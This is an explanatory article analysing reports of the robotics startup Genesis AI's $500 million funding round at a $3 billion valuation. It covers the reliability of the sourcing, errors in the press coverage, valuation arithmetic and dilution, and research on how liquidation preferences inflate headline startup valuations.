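# Genesis AI's reported talks to raise $500 million at a $3 billion valuation

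## What was reported about Genesis AI in July 2026

Genesis AI is a French-American startup that builds general-purpose robots and the software that controls them. Zhou Xian and Théophile Gervet founded it in 2024. On 23 July 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the company was in talks to raise about $500 million at a valuation of roughly $3 billion. Genesis AI had announced its first large funding, $105 million, a year before.

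The Next Web's *Genesis AI is in talks to raise about $500m* later reported that the investment firm Premji Invest was in discussions to lead the round, and that two other firms, HSG and Northzone, were considering further investment. It described the $3 billion as the company's value before the new money. Genesis AI had not confirmed the raise, and none of the firms had commented. Nobody had disclosed when the round might close, or how much of the $500 million would go to the company and how much would buy shares from existing owners. The Next Web warned that private rounds sometimes shrink or fall through before anyone signs. On 17 November 2026, Genesis AI announced that it had raised $500 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to CNA's *French robot maker Genesis raises $500 million at $3.5 billion valuation*.

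Two of the three firms had already invested in Genesis AI. Leprince-Ringuet's *Ex-Mistral employee raises $105m for AI and robotics startup* (2025) lists HSG, a Hong Kong venture capital firm formerly called Sequoia China, and Northzone, a European one, among the company's 2025 investors. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Raises $105 Million Seed From US, China VCs* (2025) called the mix of American and Chinese backers a rarity in an industry that splits along geopolitical lines.

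Premji Invest is not on the 2025 list. It invests the endowment of Azim Premji, who made his fortune building the Indian IT company Wipro, and takes no outside capital. Its AI investments since 2021 have gone mostly to American companies, in rounds from the earliest stage to the latest, according to Business Standard's *Premji Invest's quiet global push with 11 hot AI bets*. Speaking about AI startups in general, its managing partner, Sandesh Patnam, worried in Business Standard's *Azim Premji puts $1.5 billion into venture firm to back AI, hardware* that companies were raising again within months, before they had built enough value to justify the new valuation.

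### The company

Zhou, the chief executive, has a doctorate in robotics from Carnegie Mellon University. Gervet, the president, was a research scientist at Mistral AI, the French developer of language models. They met as graduate students in a Carnegie Mellon laboratory, according to Xataka's *Sin cabeza y con 500 millones más*. urdesignmag's *Genesis AI’s Eno Robot Rejects the Humanoid Playbook* dates the founding to December 2024, which is consistent with Leprince-Ringuet's remark in July 2025 that the company had launched six months earlier. The company first used the name Genesis Robotics.

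News reports place the company in different cities. Its launch statement, Genesis AI (2025), lists Paris and Palo Alto, Leprince-Ringuet gave Paris and San Francisco in the same week, and the company's press release of May 2026, Genesis AI's *GENE 26.5* (2026), lists Paris and San Carlos. The three Californian cities are all in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the difference matters little. The company's presence in both France and California explains why CNA calls it French while The Robot Report's *Genesis AI launches Eno general-purpose robot* (2026) calls it a San Carlos company. More recently, it has expanded into London. Its staff grew from 22 people in July 2025 to about 60 in mid-2026, split roughly evenly between Europe and the United States.

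Genesis AI is related to the open-source Genesis physics-simulation project, although The Next Web told readers not to confuse the two. In *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* (2026), Genesis AI writes that its team released the first version of its simulator, under the name Genesis, before founding the business.

Genesis AI's product has also changed. At launch, the company promised a "universal robotics foundation model" and a platform for other people's machines, and Gervet wrote of controlling any robot for any task. The Next Web still described the product as software rather than hardware in July 2026, but by then Genesis AI had designed its own robotic hand and shown its own robot. The $3 billion would therefore value a company that also develops hardware, which costs more to produce than software.

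The public record before the Bloomberg story is short:

- 1 July 2025: Genesis AI comes out of stealth, the period in which a startup works without publicity, and announces its $105 million.
- 6 May 2026: Genesis AI announces GENE-26.5, its first model for controlling robots, with a robotic hand and a data-collection glove.
- 27 May 2026: Genesis AI releases Genesis World 1.0, the rebuilt simulator.
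- 16 June 2026: the company shows Eno, a wheeled robot, in Genesis AI's *Meet Eno* (2026), and plans production and first customer deployments by the end of the year.
- 23 July 2026: Bloomberg reports the funding talks.

Three of the five entries date from the eleven weeks before the talks became public. Until May 2026, outsiders had almost nothing to judge the company by except its founders, backers and stated plan.

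The launch statement put the contribution of physical labour to world output at $30–40 trillion a year and said that over 95% of it remained unautomated. The Next Web repeated the upper figure and observed that it makes a $3 billion valuation look modest. But the total wage bill for physical work is the most that all robot makers together could ever replace, and it doesn't show what a 60-person company might earn.

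### Funding rounds and valuations

A seed round is a startup's earliest institutional capital, and it pays for developing a product and a business model. Companies are hard to value at that stage, so seed investors often use convertible notes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) defines a convertible note as a loan that can convert into another security, typically preferred stock at the next funding round. Holders of preferred stock are paid before ordinary shareholders when a company is sold. Part of Genesis AI's $105 million took the form of convertible bonds and debt.

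A Series A usually follows the seed round. Carta's *Series A funding* (2026) explains that it is the first priced round for most startups, meaning that investors agree on a value for the whole company, which determines the share price. Carta, which keeps share registers for startups, adds that companies at this stage usually have a viable product and some evidence that customers want it. The New Indian Express' *Premji, Khosla, Schmidt in Genesis AI’s $500-mn deal* reported in November that Genesis AI's round was a Series A, but in June 2026 the company was still planning to begin production. The label therefore identifies the round's place in the funding sequence but is a poor guide to how far the business had developed.

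According to Holloway, a publisher of business guides, the lead investor in such a round commits first, sets the terms for the other investors, invests the most and usually takes a board seat. In July Premji Invest was only in discussions to lead. If no other firm had committed, the terms were not yet set and the $3 billion valuation was still under negotiation. The next step would have been a term sheet, which sets out the amount, the valuation and the main conditions. Carta advises companies to allow six to eight weeks between the term sheet and closing, while lawyers go through the accounts and draft the contracts.

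A valuation can mean two things. The pre-money valuation is the agreed value of the company before the new investment goes in. The post-money valuation includes it, and StartEngine's *Private Market Glossary* notes that this second figure determines how much of the company the new investors own:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new investment

new investors' share = new investment ÷ post-money valuation

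Adding the $500 million to the $3 billion valuation reported in July gives a post-money valuation of $3.5 billion. The new investors would own 14.3% of the company ($500 million divided by $3.5 billion), assuming all the money buys new shares. Someone who owned 10% of Genesis AI before the round would own about 8.6% after it, a reduction investors call dilution.

If $3 billion were instead the post-money figure, the existing company would be worth $2.5 billion, which is $500 million less for its current owners, and the new investors would own 16.7% of the company after the round. A hurried reader of the July coverage could easily have mistaken the figure for post-money. The Next Web's article opens by saying that a round of this size would value the company at roughly $3 billion, which sounds like a post-money figure, and only later calls it pre-money.

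Carta put the median seed round in the second quarter of 2026 at $4.5 million, so Genesis AI's was about 23 times the median. The median Series A raised $14.7 million at a post-money valuation of $76.3 million. The round reported in July would be 34 times as large, at 46 times the valuation. AI companies are valued well above the general median, and Carta puts a typical Series A valuation for a developer of foundation models near $300 million. Genesis AI's would still be more than eleven times that.

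The 14.3% stake on offer was much less unusual, since Series A investors usually take 10–30% of a company, with a median of 18.7%. Peter Walker, formerly Carta's head of insights, argues that a valuation is often just the result of how much cash a company raises and how much dilution its founders accept. On that view, a good deal of the $3 billion follows from the decision to raise $500 million. Any company that raised this sum at the median dilution would have a post-money valuation of about $2.7 billion, regardless of what it had built. It is harder to explain why a robotics startup needs $500 million so early, but much of the reason has to do with data.

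### Robot foundation models and the shortage of data

Genesis AI's plan centres on a robot foundation model, a large model that developers train on varied data to control robots across many tasks and then adapt to particular ones. Such a model typically takes in camera images, readings from the robot's joints and an instruction in words, and outputs a sequence of movements. By contrast, engineers program a conventional industrial robot arm for one job in one place and reprogram it when the job changes. Charly Mwangi of Eclipse, one of the two firms that led the seed round, said in the launch statement that even the most automated industries rarely have more than one robot for every 30 people, because so many tasks call for dexterity or judgement that current robots lack.

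*Genie Envisioner* (Liao et al., 2026) describes a published research system that combines a video model with a lighter network for controlling a robot. The video model was trained on more than a million episodes of manipulation, which means handling objects. Given an instruction, it forms a compressed representation of how the scene changes as a robot acts in it, and the lighter network converts that representation into robot movements. The system needs little additional supervision to work on robots with different bodies. Genesis AI claims in *GENE-26.5* (2026) that its own model can cook, do laboratory work and play the piano, all with the same hardware.

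The episodes are hard to get. Developers of language models started with an enormous stock of text that people had already written for other purposes and put online, but robotics has no such stock. A useful training record pairs what the robot's cameras and sensors registered with the movement that came next, moment by moment, and hardly any such records exist except those made on purpose. Kanu Gulati of Khosla Ventures, the other lead investor in the seed round, gave this as the reason AI for the physical world had not grown the way language models had.

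The usual way to make the records is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while its sensors log every movement. This is slow because an hour of work on one robot yields at most an hour of data. It may also be very expensive. The Next Web's *Genesis AI thinks the humanoid hype is wrong* gives a reported cost of up to $6,000 an hour, without a breakdown, so the figure is best read as an upper limit. At that rate, a million half-minute episodes, or more than 8,000 hours of recording, would cost about $50 million.

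A large volume of recordings is also not enough, because they have to cover the different lighting, surfaces, objects and obstacles of real workplaces. A robot that has mastered one bench may fail at the next. *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026), from World Labs, another company working on the problem, likewise reports that each new task or environment can require a lot of manual effort, and that failures on physical hardware are slow to find and costly to recover from.

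Cheaper sources of practice data each have a defect. Video of people at work is plentiful, but it does not record how hard a hand is gripping, and a human hand differs from a robot's in shape and movement, a mismatch roboticists call the embodiment gap. Genesis AI's approach is to build a robotic hand that matches the human one and to have workers wear a sensor glove during their ordinary jobs. Simulation can produce practice data in almost any quantity, but a robot may behave differently in the physical world, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap.

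The July coverage appears to be out of date on simulation. Generating synthetic data was central to Genesis AI's pitch in 2025, and The Next Web still reported in July 2026 that the company had trained its model partly on such data. But two months earlier, the company wrote that it had found real-world data affordable to collect at the scale it needed, and that it was using simulation to test its models but had not yet trained them on simulated data.

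## Checking a report of funding talks

The Next Web published the outdated claim about synthetic data on 24 July 2026, in an article that combined Bloomberg's report from the day before with later details about the investors and general background on the company. Most people learn of funding talks from articles like this. To judge the $3 billion valuation, a reader has to work out which statements came from someone who knew about the deal and which a writer added afterwards.

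### The original report and its sources

*Rumor Has It* (Ahern and Sosyura, 2015) measured the accuracy of business journalism by checking whether merger rumours came true. To find the first report of each rumour, Ahern and Sosyura followed the credits in each article back to one that cited no other outlet, a method that also works for funding news. Their sample had 2,142 articles about 501 rumours, so more than three quarters of the articles were not first reports.

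In July, The Next Web credited Bloomberg with the report of Genesis AI's funding talks. *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot* (Dina, 2026) also credited Bloomberg, after the company announced the round. The names of the three investment firms are harder to trace because The Next Web attributed them only to reporting that followed Bloomberg's, without naming an outlet. It also gave no source for the statement that $3 billion was a pre-money figure.

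The next step is to count independent sources. Bloomberg cited "people familiar with the matter", which means at least two people but does not show whether they learned of the talks separately. Two employees of the same investor, or two people briefed by the same founder, count as one source. The Next Web took the $500 million figure from Bloomberg, so its article is not another source for it. The follow-up reporting contained new facts, but the same people could have given them to a second journalist. A cautious reader would therefore count one independent source for the price and perhaps a second for the investors' names.

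Anonymous sourcing is not in itself a reason to doubt a report. Ahern and Sosyura found that 92% of merger rumours came from unnamed sources and that anonymity had no relation to whether a rumour came true. Silence from the company is also normal, as the takeover target declined to comment in 46% of their cases. Rumours that the target confirmed were much more likely to prove accurate, but Genesis AI did not confirm the talks.

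Bloomberg's reputation is only slightly reassuring. Melin's article about the same research is headlined *Accurate Merger Reporting Leads To Profit; Bloomberg Tops List*. But Ahern and Sosyura concluded that the journalist matters more than the newspaper. Reporters were more often right if they were older, had a journalism degree or specialised in the target's industry.

### Who could have leaked, and why

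Several groups know about a funding round before it closes: the founders, some of their staff, existing shareholders, lawyers, the investors in negotiation and any investors who declined. Nobody has identified Bloomberg's sources, so a reader can only ask how each group's interests might have shaped the story.

The company and its early backers stood to gain most from the figure. When other investors read that a large investor may lead a round at $3 billion, they take it as a sign that somebody else has found the price acceptable and that they have little time left. Such news works best in the kind of market that worried Sandesh Patnam of Premji Invest. Business Standard quoted him as seeing little behind some new valuations except "investor appetite to just be involved". A higher price also raises the recorded value of the seed investors' shares.

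An investor who is still negotiating usually wants to keep the talks quiet, since publicity attracts competitors. But they might leak the talks to be associated with a sought-after company, and an investor who has lost the deal might leak them to disrupt it.

Private takeovers provide some evidence on how leaks affect a deal. Alperovych, Cumming and colleagues (2021), in *M&A rumors about unlisted firms*, examined 68,044 completed or abandoned acquisitions of unlisted companies in 88 countries between 1996 and 2017. About 26% leaked early. The source was often unknown, but when the researchers could identify it, it was more often the buyer than the company for sale. They estimated that a leak raised the price of completed deals by 16% but cut the likelihood of completion by 26%, so a seller who leaks to push up the price risks losing the deal.

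A leak about funding talks was less risky for Genesis AI than a leak about an acquisition would have been. An acquisition normally depends on one buyer, whereas a startup can replace an investor who drops out of a funding round, or make the round smaller. The motive to leak a flattering price is just as strong in a funding round. In July, it therefore made sense to read the $3 billion as a price that someone on the selling side might have wanted published, and not yet as one that investors had accepted.

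### Stated and missing terms

Reports of funding talks vary considerably in the details they give. The table compares Bloomberg's story about Genesis AI with three others about robotics startups. Bloomberg's *AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Nab $1 Billion* (2026) is about Physical Intelligence, which develops models for controlling robots. Drew and Roof's *Google-Backed Apptronik in Talks to Raise Funding at $5 Billion Valuation* covers a maker of humanoid robots. The Information, a technology news site, reported on Dyna Robotics, which builds robots that master one task at a time.

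| Company | Amount under discussion | Reported valuation | Does it include the new money? | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis AI | About $500 million | About $3 billion | No, according to later coverage | "People familiar with the matter" |
| Physical Intelligence | About $1 billion | More than $11 billion | Yes | People familiar with the matter |
| Apptronik | At least $400 million | $5 billion | No | Two people familiar with the discussions |
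| Dyna Robotics | Probably more than $100 million | $600 million | Yes | One person involved in the process |

Headline valuations can't be compared without the fourth column, because some include the new money and others don't. Apptronik's $5 billion excludes it and rises to at least $5.4 billion once it is added. Dyna's $600 million already includes it, which implies that investors were valuing the existing company at less than $500 million.

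The Dyna story is also the clearest about how unsettled the deal was. Dyna was considering several offers and had not decided how much to raise. The July coverage of Genesis AI did not show how far its talks had got. It reported no signed term sheet and did not describe the investors' liquidation preference, which is their right to be repaid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or wound up. Two rounds at the same valuation can be very different deals if one gives investors much stronger protection.

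The amount can also be uncertain, even when the reporting is good. Before Genesis AI announced its $105 million seed round, Sifted, a news site that covers European startups, reported that the company had raised at least $85 million. That report was correct because it said "at least", but the announced sum was 24% higher. Sifted understood that the money had arrived in several instalments, which can leave an accurate early figure incomplete.

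### Errors in the July coverage

Repetition can make a report look better supported than it is and can also introduce mistakes. The Next Web's article accurately repeated the terms Bloomberg reported, but it contained three errors about the company.

Its warning against confusing the startup with the open-source Genesis simulator was mistaken. *Genesis World*, Genesis AI's documentation for the simulator, states that the company now officially supports the project.

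The claim about synthetic data is probably left over from July 2025, when PYMNTS's *Robotics Startup Genesis AI Launches With $105 Million in Funding* reported that the company relied on synthetic data because real-world data was too expensive and slow to collect. The Robot Report later listed gloves, head-mounted cameras and internet video as the company's data sources.

Finally, The Next Web wrote that Genesis AI was selling "software rather than steel", five weeks after the company had presented Eno and said it was developing more robot designs. At its launch, Genesis AI (2025) had called itself a "full-stack robotics company", meaning one that builds both the machines and the software. The Next Web's article also contradicted its own description by discussing the robotic hands that the company designs.

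The Next Web made a smaller mistake about dates, placing the new round within 12 months of the seed round, which Genesis AI had announced almost 13 months earlier.

All of these mistakes are in the background material, where a writer under time pressure is most likely to rely on old articles. They don't cast doubt on the $500 million or $3 billion figures, which came from Bloomberg's sources. But they could mislead someone judging whether $3 billion was reasonable, because they make the business look cheaper to run than it is.

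Wide coverage is some evidence that a report is true. Ahern and Sosyura found that a rumour was more likely to come true when more outlets reported it on the first day. The most likely reason is that editors repeat stories they find credible or can confirm. An outlet that only credits Bloomberg offers some evidence that Bloomberg is reliable, but it has no additional knowledge of the deal.

### How often such reports prove right

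No one appears to have measured the accuracy of reports about startup funding talks, so any estimate has to start from research on takeover rumours. Ahern and Sosyura studied 501 takeover rumours from 2000 to 2011 and counted a rumour as accurate if the target received a public bid within a year, whether or not the deal went through. They found that 33% were accurate. The figure was 27.5% within six months, and only 15% of the rumours led to a bid from a buyer named in the first article.

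The average is a poor guide to a story like Bloomberg's, because 51% of those rumours were only speculation that a company might attract a buyer, and only 27% described talks already under way. Articles that reported actual talks, gave a price or listed more possible buyers were more likely to be right, while those that used words such as "maybe" and "appears" were less likely to be. Rumours about famous companies were also less likely to be right, presumably because a famous name makes a story worth printing even when the evidence is thin. The Genesis AI story is among the stronger reports on nearly all these measures. It described talks, an amount and a price, later coverage named three investors, and few newspaper readers would have recognised the company.

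The comparison is limited because about 88% of the companies in the merger study were listed on a stock exchange, where a trader can profit by spreading a false rumour. Alperovych and colleagues avoided that problem by studying unlisted companies and still found that only 35% of leaked deals closed, compared with 76% of those that didn't leak.

Both of those percentages need adjusting, because the researchers classified every deal without an official announcement as leaked. This puts many of the failures in the leaked group and lowers its success rate. It also raises the other group's rate, since deals that collapsed in secret left no record to count. The 76% is the completion rate for deals that had already been officially announced, which is a later stage than talks.

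Funding talks like those Bloomberg reported probably fall between the two figures, nearer the upper one, because a round doesn't require the owners to give up the company and can still close if an investor drops out. A reasonable estimate is that 60–80% of such reports, when they come from an established outlet and give both an amount and a valuation, are followed within a year by a round of roughly that size. This estimate is a judgement from related evidence, not a measured rate. The chance that the amount, valuation and lead investor all turn out as reported must be lower, since each can change separately.

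Testing the estimate by comparing a few well-known stories about AI startups with the announcements that followed would nearly always make press reports look more reliable than they are. Companies announce completed rounds, and journalists then recall the earlier scoop, but companies whose talks fail announce nothing. Examples found by searching for finished rounds therefore leave out the failures. They also tend to come from the same few years, when investors were eager to fund AI and companies could raise money unusually easily.

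Even a fair sample would tell us little if it were small. If someone picked five reports at random and all five proved right, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from a little over half to nearly 100%. Even at a rate of 55%, all five would prove right about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05).

### The November announcement

Genesis AI announced its round on 17 November 2026, 117 days after Bloomberg's report. The New Indian Express said the $3.5 billion valuation was post-money, so it can be compared directly with the $3 billion reported in July.

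| | Reported in July | Announced in November |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | About $500 million | $500 million |
| Pre-money valuation | About $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Lead investors | Premji Invest, in discussions | Premji Invest, Khosla Ventures and Eclipse |
| HSG | Considering an investment | Took part |
| Northzone | Considering an investment | Not among the investors named in news reports |

The amount and the valuation matched. The later headline figure is $500 million higher only because it includes the new money, though a reader who compared only the headlines might have thought the price had risen since July.

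The July reports were right about Premji Invest, which led the round, and HSG, which invested. Premji Invest led jointly with Khosla Ventures and Eclipse, which had led the seed round but which July's coverage had not connected with the new one. Northzone is missing from the lists of backers in Dina, CNA and The New Indian Express, but those lists were partial, so it may still have invested. Dina's list also includes the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD, as well as Samsung Next and Ericsson Ventures, none of which the July reports mentioned.

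This is a very good result by the standards of the merger research. The deal came within four months and the reported lead investor led it, although that name came from follow-up coverage and can't confidently be credited to Bloomberg's first report. One success does little to change the general estimate, but it suggests that Bloomberg's sources knew the terms well and that the $3 billion wasn't just an opening demand that investors later bargained down.

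Shares in AI companies fell sharply in early November, less than two weeks before Genesis AI made its news public. The evidence doesn't show that investors had considered the fall and still thought the company was worth $3 billion.

Investors normally agree the price in the term sheet, well before any announcement. Carta puts the usual interval between term sheet and closing at six to eight weeks. If the round closed on the day it was announced, that interval would date the term sheet to between 22 September and 6 October, a month or more before shares fell. An earlier closing would mean an earlier term sheet, and companies often wait to announce a round until they have a product or a hiring campaign to promote. Genesis AI had already raised its seed round in several tranches over a period and announced the total at the end.

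Neither CNA nor The New Indian Express gives a signing date. If the final contracts were unsigned in early November, the investors could have tried to renegotiate, and their decision to go ahead would be mild evidence that they still accepted the price. If they had signed in September or October, the fall in shares could not have influenced their decision.

The match between the July and November figures confirms that Bloomberg reported the terms correctly, but it doesn't provide two separate valuations of Genesis AI, because the investors may have settled on $3 billion in the summer and never reconsidered it.

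## Working out what a $3 billion price implies

The earlier stakes, 14.3% if $3 billion is the pre-money valuation and 16.7% if it is the post-money one, assume that the whole $500 million buys new shares in Genesis AI. If existing owners had sold $100 million of their own shares in the round, the company would have received only $400 million. With a $3 billion pre-money valuation, its post-money valuation would then have been $3.4 billion, and the new investors would have held 14.7%. The $3.5 billion valuation that Genesis AI announced in November fits a round almost entirely of new shares, provided the pre-money valuation was still $3 billion.

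### The seed round and the step-up

The step-up is the new pre-money valuation divided by the previous round's post-money valuation. It measures how much investors raised their estimate of the company's value between rounds. For Genesis AI, the previous round's post-money valuation is missing. Khosla Ventures and Eclipse led that round, a $105 million seed. Leprince-Ringuet names the French public bank Bpifrance, HSG, Northzone, Fly Ventures and five French investment firms among the other backers, along with the French billionaire Xavier Niel and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. None of these investors published the valuation. According to a news agency report that Euronext carried in June 2026, Genesis AI's valuation was not immediately available.

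Estimating the step-up requires guessing what share of the company the $105 million bought. The 20% and 30% cases below are plausible guesses, and the 10% case shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed share.

| Stake bought for $105 million | Implied seed post-money valuation | Step-up to $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.05 billion | 2.9 times |
| 20% | $525 million | 5.7 times |
| 30% | $350 million | 8.6 times |

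In PitchBook's *VC Valuation Estimates*, the median company's valuation grew by 51% a year from Series A to Series B, and a quarter of companies more than doubled theirs. Growth slows at each later stage, so the rate from seed to Series A, which PitchBook doesn't list, is probably higher. Even so, a 5.7-fold rise would be exceptional. That is about fivefold a year counting from the announcement in July 2025, or threefold a year if the seed investors agreed their price when the company was founded in December 2024.

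These estimates are shaky because the seed round had several parts, each of which affects the calculation differently. The first $85 million arrived in two tranches, according to Sifted's *Ex-Mistral employee closes $85m round for AI and robotics startup* (2025), and the full $105 million combined equity, convertible bonds and debt.

Tranches can have different prices. For example, early backers might pay $35 million for 25% of the company, valuing it at $140 million, and later investors might pay $70 million for 10%, valuing it at $700 million. The second sale dilutes the first group to 22.5%, so together they own 32.5%. Dividing the combined $105 million by 32.5% gives a seed valuation of $323 million, which makes the step-up to $3 billion 9.3 times. Measured from the most recent valuation of $700 million, the step-up is only 4.3 times.

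Ordinary debt buys no shares. The company has to repay it, and if the business fails, lenders are repaid before shareholders receive anything. Counting debt as payment for a stake makes the seed valuation look too high and the step-up too low.

When a convertible bond turns into shares, the number of shares is the loan plus any interest, divided by a conversion price. That price is often lower than the one new investors pay, as a reward for lending earlier. The contract may set a percentage discount or a cap, the highest company valuation at which the loan converts.

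The terms of Genesis AI's bonds are not public, so take an invented case in which $30 million of the seed money was convertible and nobody had converted before the new round. Ignoring interest, the bonds could turn into very different stakes:

- With no discount, the holders get $30 million of shares at the new price, or 0.9% of a $3.5 billion company.
- With a 20% discount, they get $37.5 million of shares, or 1.1%.
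- With a cap of $500 million, they pay a sixth of the new price and get $180 million of shares, or 5.1%.

The other $75 million would have bought ordinary seed shares. If it bought 20% of the company, the seed post-money valuation was $375 million and the step-up is 8 times rather than 5.7 times.

If the $3 billion pre-money valuation already counts the converted shares, the founders and other existing owners bear all the dilution from the conversion, and the new investors keep their 14.3%. If the converted shares come on top, the post-money valuation in the capped case rises to $3.68 billion and the new investors own 13.6%. November's figure of $3.5 billion equals the July price plus the new money, which suggests that the $3 billion included any conversion, or that the converted amount was too small to show after rounding.

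All that the public evidence supports is that the price probably rose severalfold within about a year and a half.

### The sale value investors need

Later rounds will dilute the new investors' 14.3% before Genesis AI is sold or floated on a stock exchange. A final stake of 10% is a reasonable assumption, since two further rounds that each sold about 16% of the company would produce it. The sale value needed for a given return is then:

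sale value = investment × target multiple ÷ final stake

If later fundraising dilutes the investors' stake to 10%, the company must be worth $25 billion for them to get a fivefold return of $2.5 billion, and $50 billion for a tenfold return. Without dilution, a fivefold return would require a value of $17.5 billion, which is $7.5 billion less.

This assumes that success is certain. An investor who puts equal sums into ten such companies, and expects nine to return nothing, needs the tenth to return at least ten times the sum invested in it to break even overall.

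| Target return | Sale value if this company succeeds | Sale value if one company in ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | $25 billion | $250 billion |
| Tenfold | $50 billion | $500 billion |

At those odds, the one success would have to sell for $50 billion to recover the money invested in all ten. Even if the other nine returned half their investment on average, reaching the fivefold target would require a sale at about $228 billion.

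A one-in-ten chance is a harsh assumption but not an absurd one. *Do Investors Overvalue Startups?* (Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, 2023) tracked investments for five years and found that 14% of venture capital investments made at Series C, two stages later than Series A, had ended in a stock market flotation, compared with 45% of mutual funds' first investments in startups. About 40% of each group were still private. Flotations can disappoint, so the share of investments that returned five or ten times the money must be lower. Premji Invest and its partners presumably think Genesis AI's odds are better than one in ten, or would accept a smaller multiple. With a one-in-three chance and a threefold target, Genesis AI would have to sell for $45 billion.

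Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026) gives a market value of about $36 billion for FANUC, the world's largest maker of industrial robots, which has annual revenue of about $5.5 billion and more than a million machines installed. At the same ratio of value to revenue, 6.5, Genesis AI would need annual revenue of $3.8 billion to be worth $25 billion, and $38 billion to be worth $250 billion. A buyer would pay a higher ratio for a company that was growing quickly, but even at twice FANUC's ratio, Genesis AI would need nearly $2 billion a year to reach the lower target, and in July it had not yet started series production.

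### Why the shares are not all worth the headline price

Analysts calculate a post-money valuation by multiplying the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares. *What Makes a Peer?* (2026), a study of private company valuations, includes ordinary shares, preferred shares and the option pool in that total. The option pool consists of shares that a company sets aside to reward employees, some of which it has not yet issued. If unissued options made up 5% of Genesis AI's total, $175 million of the $3.5 billion post-money valuation would be for shares that nobody owns.

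A larger problem is that the newest shares usually carry rights that the others lack. The most common is a liquidation preference of one times the investment. In a sale, the holder can either get the original investment back first or convert to ordinary shares and take a proportional part of the price.

Genesis AI's terms are not public, so this example uses standard ones. The new investors put in $500 million for 14.3% of the company. The seed investors put in $105 million for 20%, which the new round dilutes to 17.1%. Both groups hold only preferred shares, with a one-times liquidation preference and equal rank, and the company has no debt. Founders and employees own the remaining 68.6%, treated here as shares already issued.

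If a buyer pays $1 billion, the new investors would get only $143 million by converting their shares, so they take their $500 million back instead. The seed investors would get $100 million by converting and $105 million by using their preference, so they don't convert either. That leaves $395 million for the founders and employees, who would have received $686 million in a proportional split.

| Sale price | New investors | Seed investors | Founders and employees |
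|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $413 million | $87 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $500 million | $105 million | $395 million |
| $2 billion | $500 million | $300 million | $1.2 billion |
| $3.5 billion | $500 million | $600 million | $2.4 billion |
| $7 billion | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | $4.8 billion |

The new investors would lose money only if the company sold for less than about $605 million, more than 80% below the headline valuation. An employee who owned 1% of the company after the round might think the stake was worth $35 million, but would receive less than $6 million from a $1 billion sale. The employee would do better if the company went public at $1 billion, because preferred shares normally convert automatically to common shares when a company lists, and the new investors' stake would then be worth $143 million. Some investors therefore negotiate a veto over low-priced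 flotations, or a right to extra shares if one happens.

This protection affects the price investors will pay, so the headline valuation can exceed the company's average value even if nobody has miscalculated or been misled. Suppose the new investors are paid first and expect two equally likely outcomes, a sale at $4.2 billion or a sale at $400 million. In the good case they convert and get $600 million, and in the bad case they take the entire $400 million. Their average payout is $500 million, the amount they invested, so the price is fair if one ignores interest. The company's average value is only $2.3 billion, and the headline figure of $3.5 billion is 52% higher.

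### Research on overstated valuations

Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, did the same calculation with real contracts. They studied 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, that were founded after 1994 and had raised venture capital between 2004 and early 2017. They had dropped another 12 because their legal filings lacked the necessary detail. Lawyers and law students read the companies' certificates of incorporation, the public documents that set out what each class of shareholder receives. The same check might be possible for Genesis AI if its parent company is registered in an American state such as Delaware. Sifted saw founding documents for a Paris company, but didn't establish whether that was the parent.

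The method assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price for their own shares:

price paid = average payout to the newest shares at exit, discounted to today

Gornall and Strebulaev calculated that payout under each contract for every possible exit value and date. They assumed that a company's value fluctuates randomly with a volatility of 90% a year, that an exit takes four years on average, and that more valuable companies are more likely to go public. They then solved for the current company value that made the two sides equal.

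Reported post-money valuations were on average 48% above the values Gornall and Strebulaev calculated, with a median of 37%. The gap exceeded 100% for 14 companies, and 65 of the 135 fell below $1 billion after they adjusted for the contracts. The most extreme cases involved unusual guarantees. The payments company Square raised money in 2014 at a reported $6 billion valuation and promised the new investors a 20% profit if it went public. Gornall and Strebulaev valued it at $2.2 billion. When Square went public a year later at $9 a share, below the $15.46 those investors had paid, it had to give them another $93 million of shares. Uber's newest investors had few special rights, and its reported valuation was only 12% above their estimate.

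The paper's worked example of a company with standard terms is a better guide to Genesis AI than the 48% average, because Genesis AI's terms may be much plainer than Square's. The company in the example has had one earlier round, has a 5% pool of unissued options, and sells 10% of itself at a $1 billion post-money valuation. Its calculated value is $771 million, so the headline valuation is 30% too high. If the new investors buy 40% instead, the excess falls to 14%, because they own so much of the company that there is less room for a gap between the headline and calculated values. Genesis AI would sell 14.3%, so if its terms are standard, the same reasoning puts its value at roughly $2.7–3.1 billion including the new cash, probably towards the lower end.

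On his website, Ben Kuhn criticized an early version of the paper for treating the timing of a sale as unrelated to the contracts. Founders have a lot of control over when to sell, and a liquidation preference discourages them from accepting a low offer that suits them but loses the investors' money. The preference could therefore make the whole company more valuable. Kuhn also doubted the assumption that unicorns carry no debt, and questioned how reliably the team had coded the legal documents and estimated the number of shares.

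Gornall and Strebulaev tested several of these points. The median excess falls from 37% to 25% if the company has debt worth 10% of its value, to 30% if unissued options are left out, or to 23% if ordinary shareholders can always choose the type of exit that suits them.

A commenter on Kuhn's post objected, citing data from the startup investment platform AngelList, that most early investments either fail almost completely or grow enormously. The right to be repaid first is worth little if no money is left. If the bad outcome in the earlier two-outcome example is worth nothing instead of $400 million, the good one has to be a $7 billion sale for the investors to break even on average, and the company's average value is then exactly $3.5 billion. A robotics startup with few sales, like Genesis AI, may well be closer to this case than a late-stage company like Square was, although its patents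 and engineers would probably attract some offer.

Later studies support the general finding but use similar models, so they are not fully independent tests. *A Valuation Model of Venture Capital-Backed Companies with Multiple Financing Rounds* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2021) extended the work to 19,000 companies and allowed for future fundraising, which the first paper had assumed would not shift value between investors. It found that the newest preferred shares were worth 56% more than ordinary shares on average. It also found that future rounds significantly reduce the value of seniority and of preferences above one times the investment, because later investors may obtain strong rights of their own.

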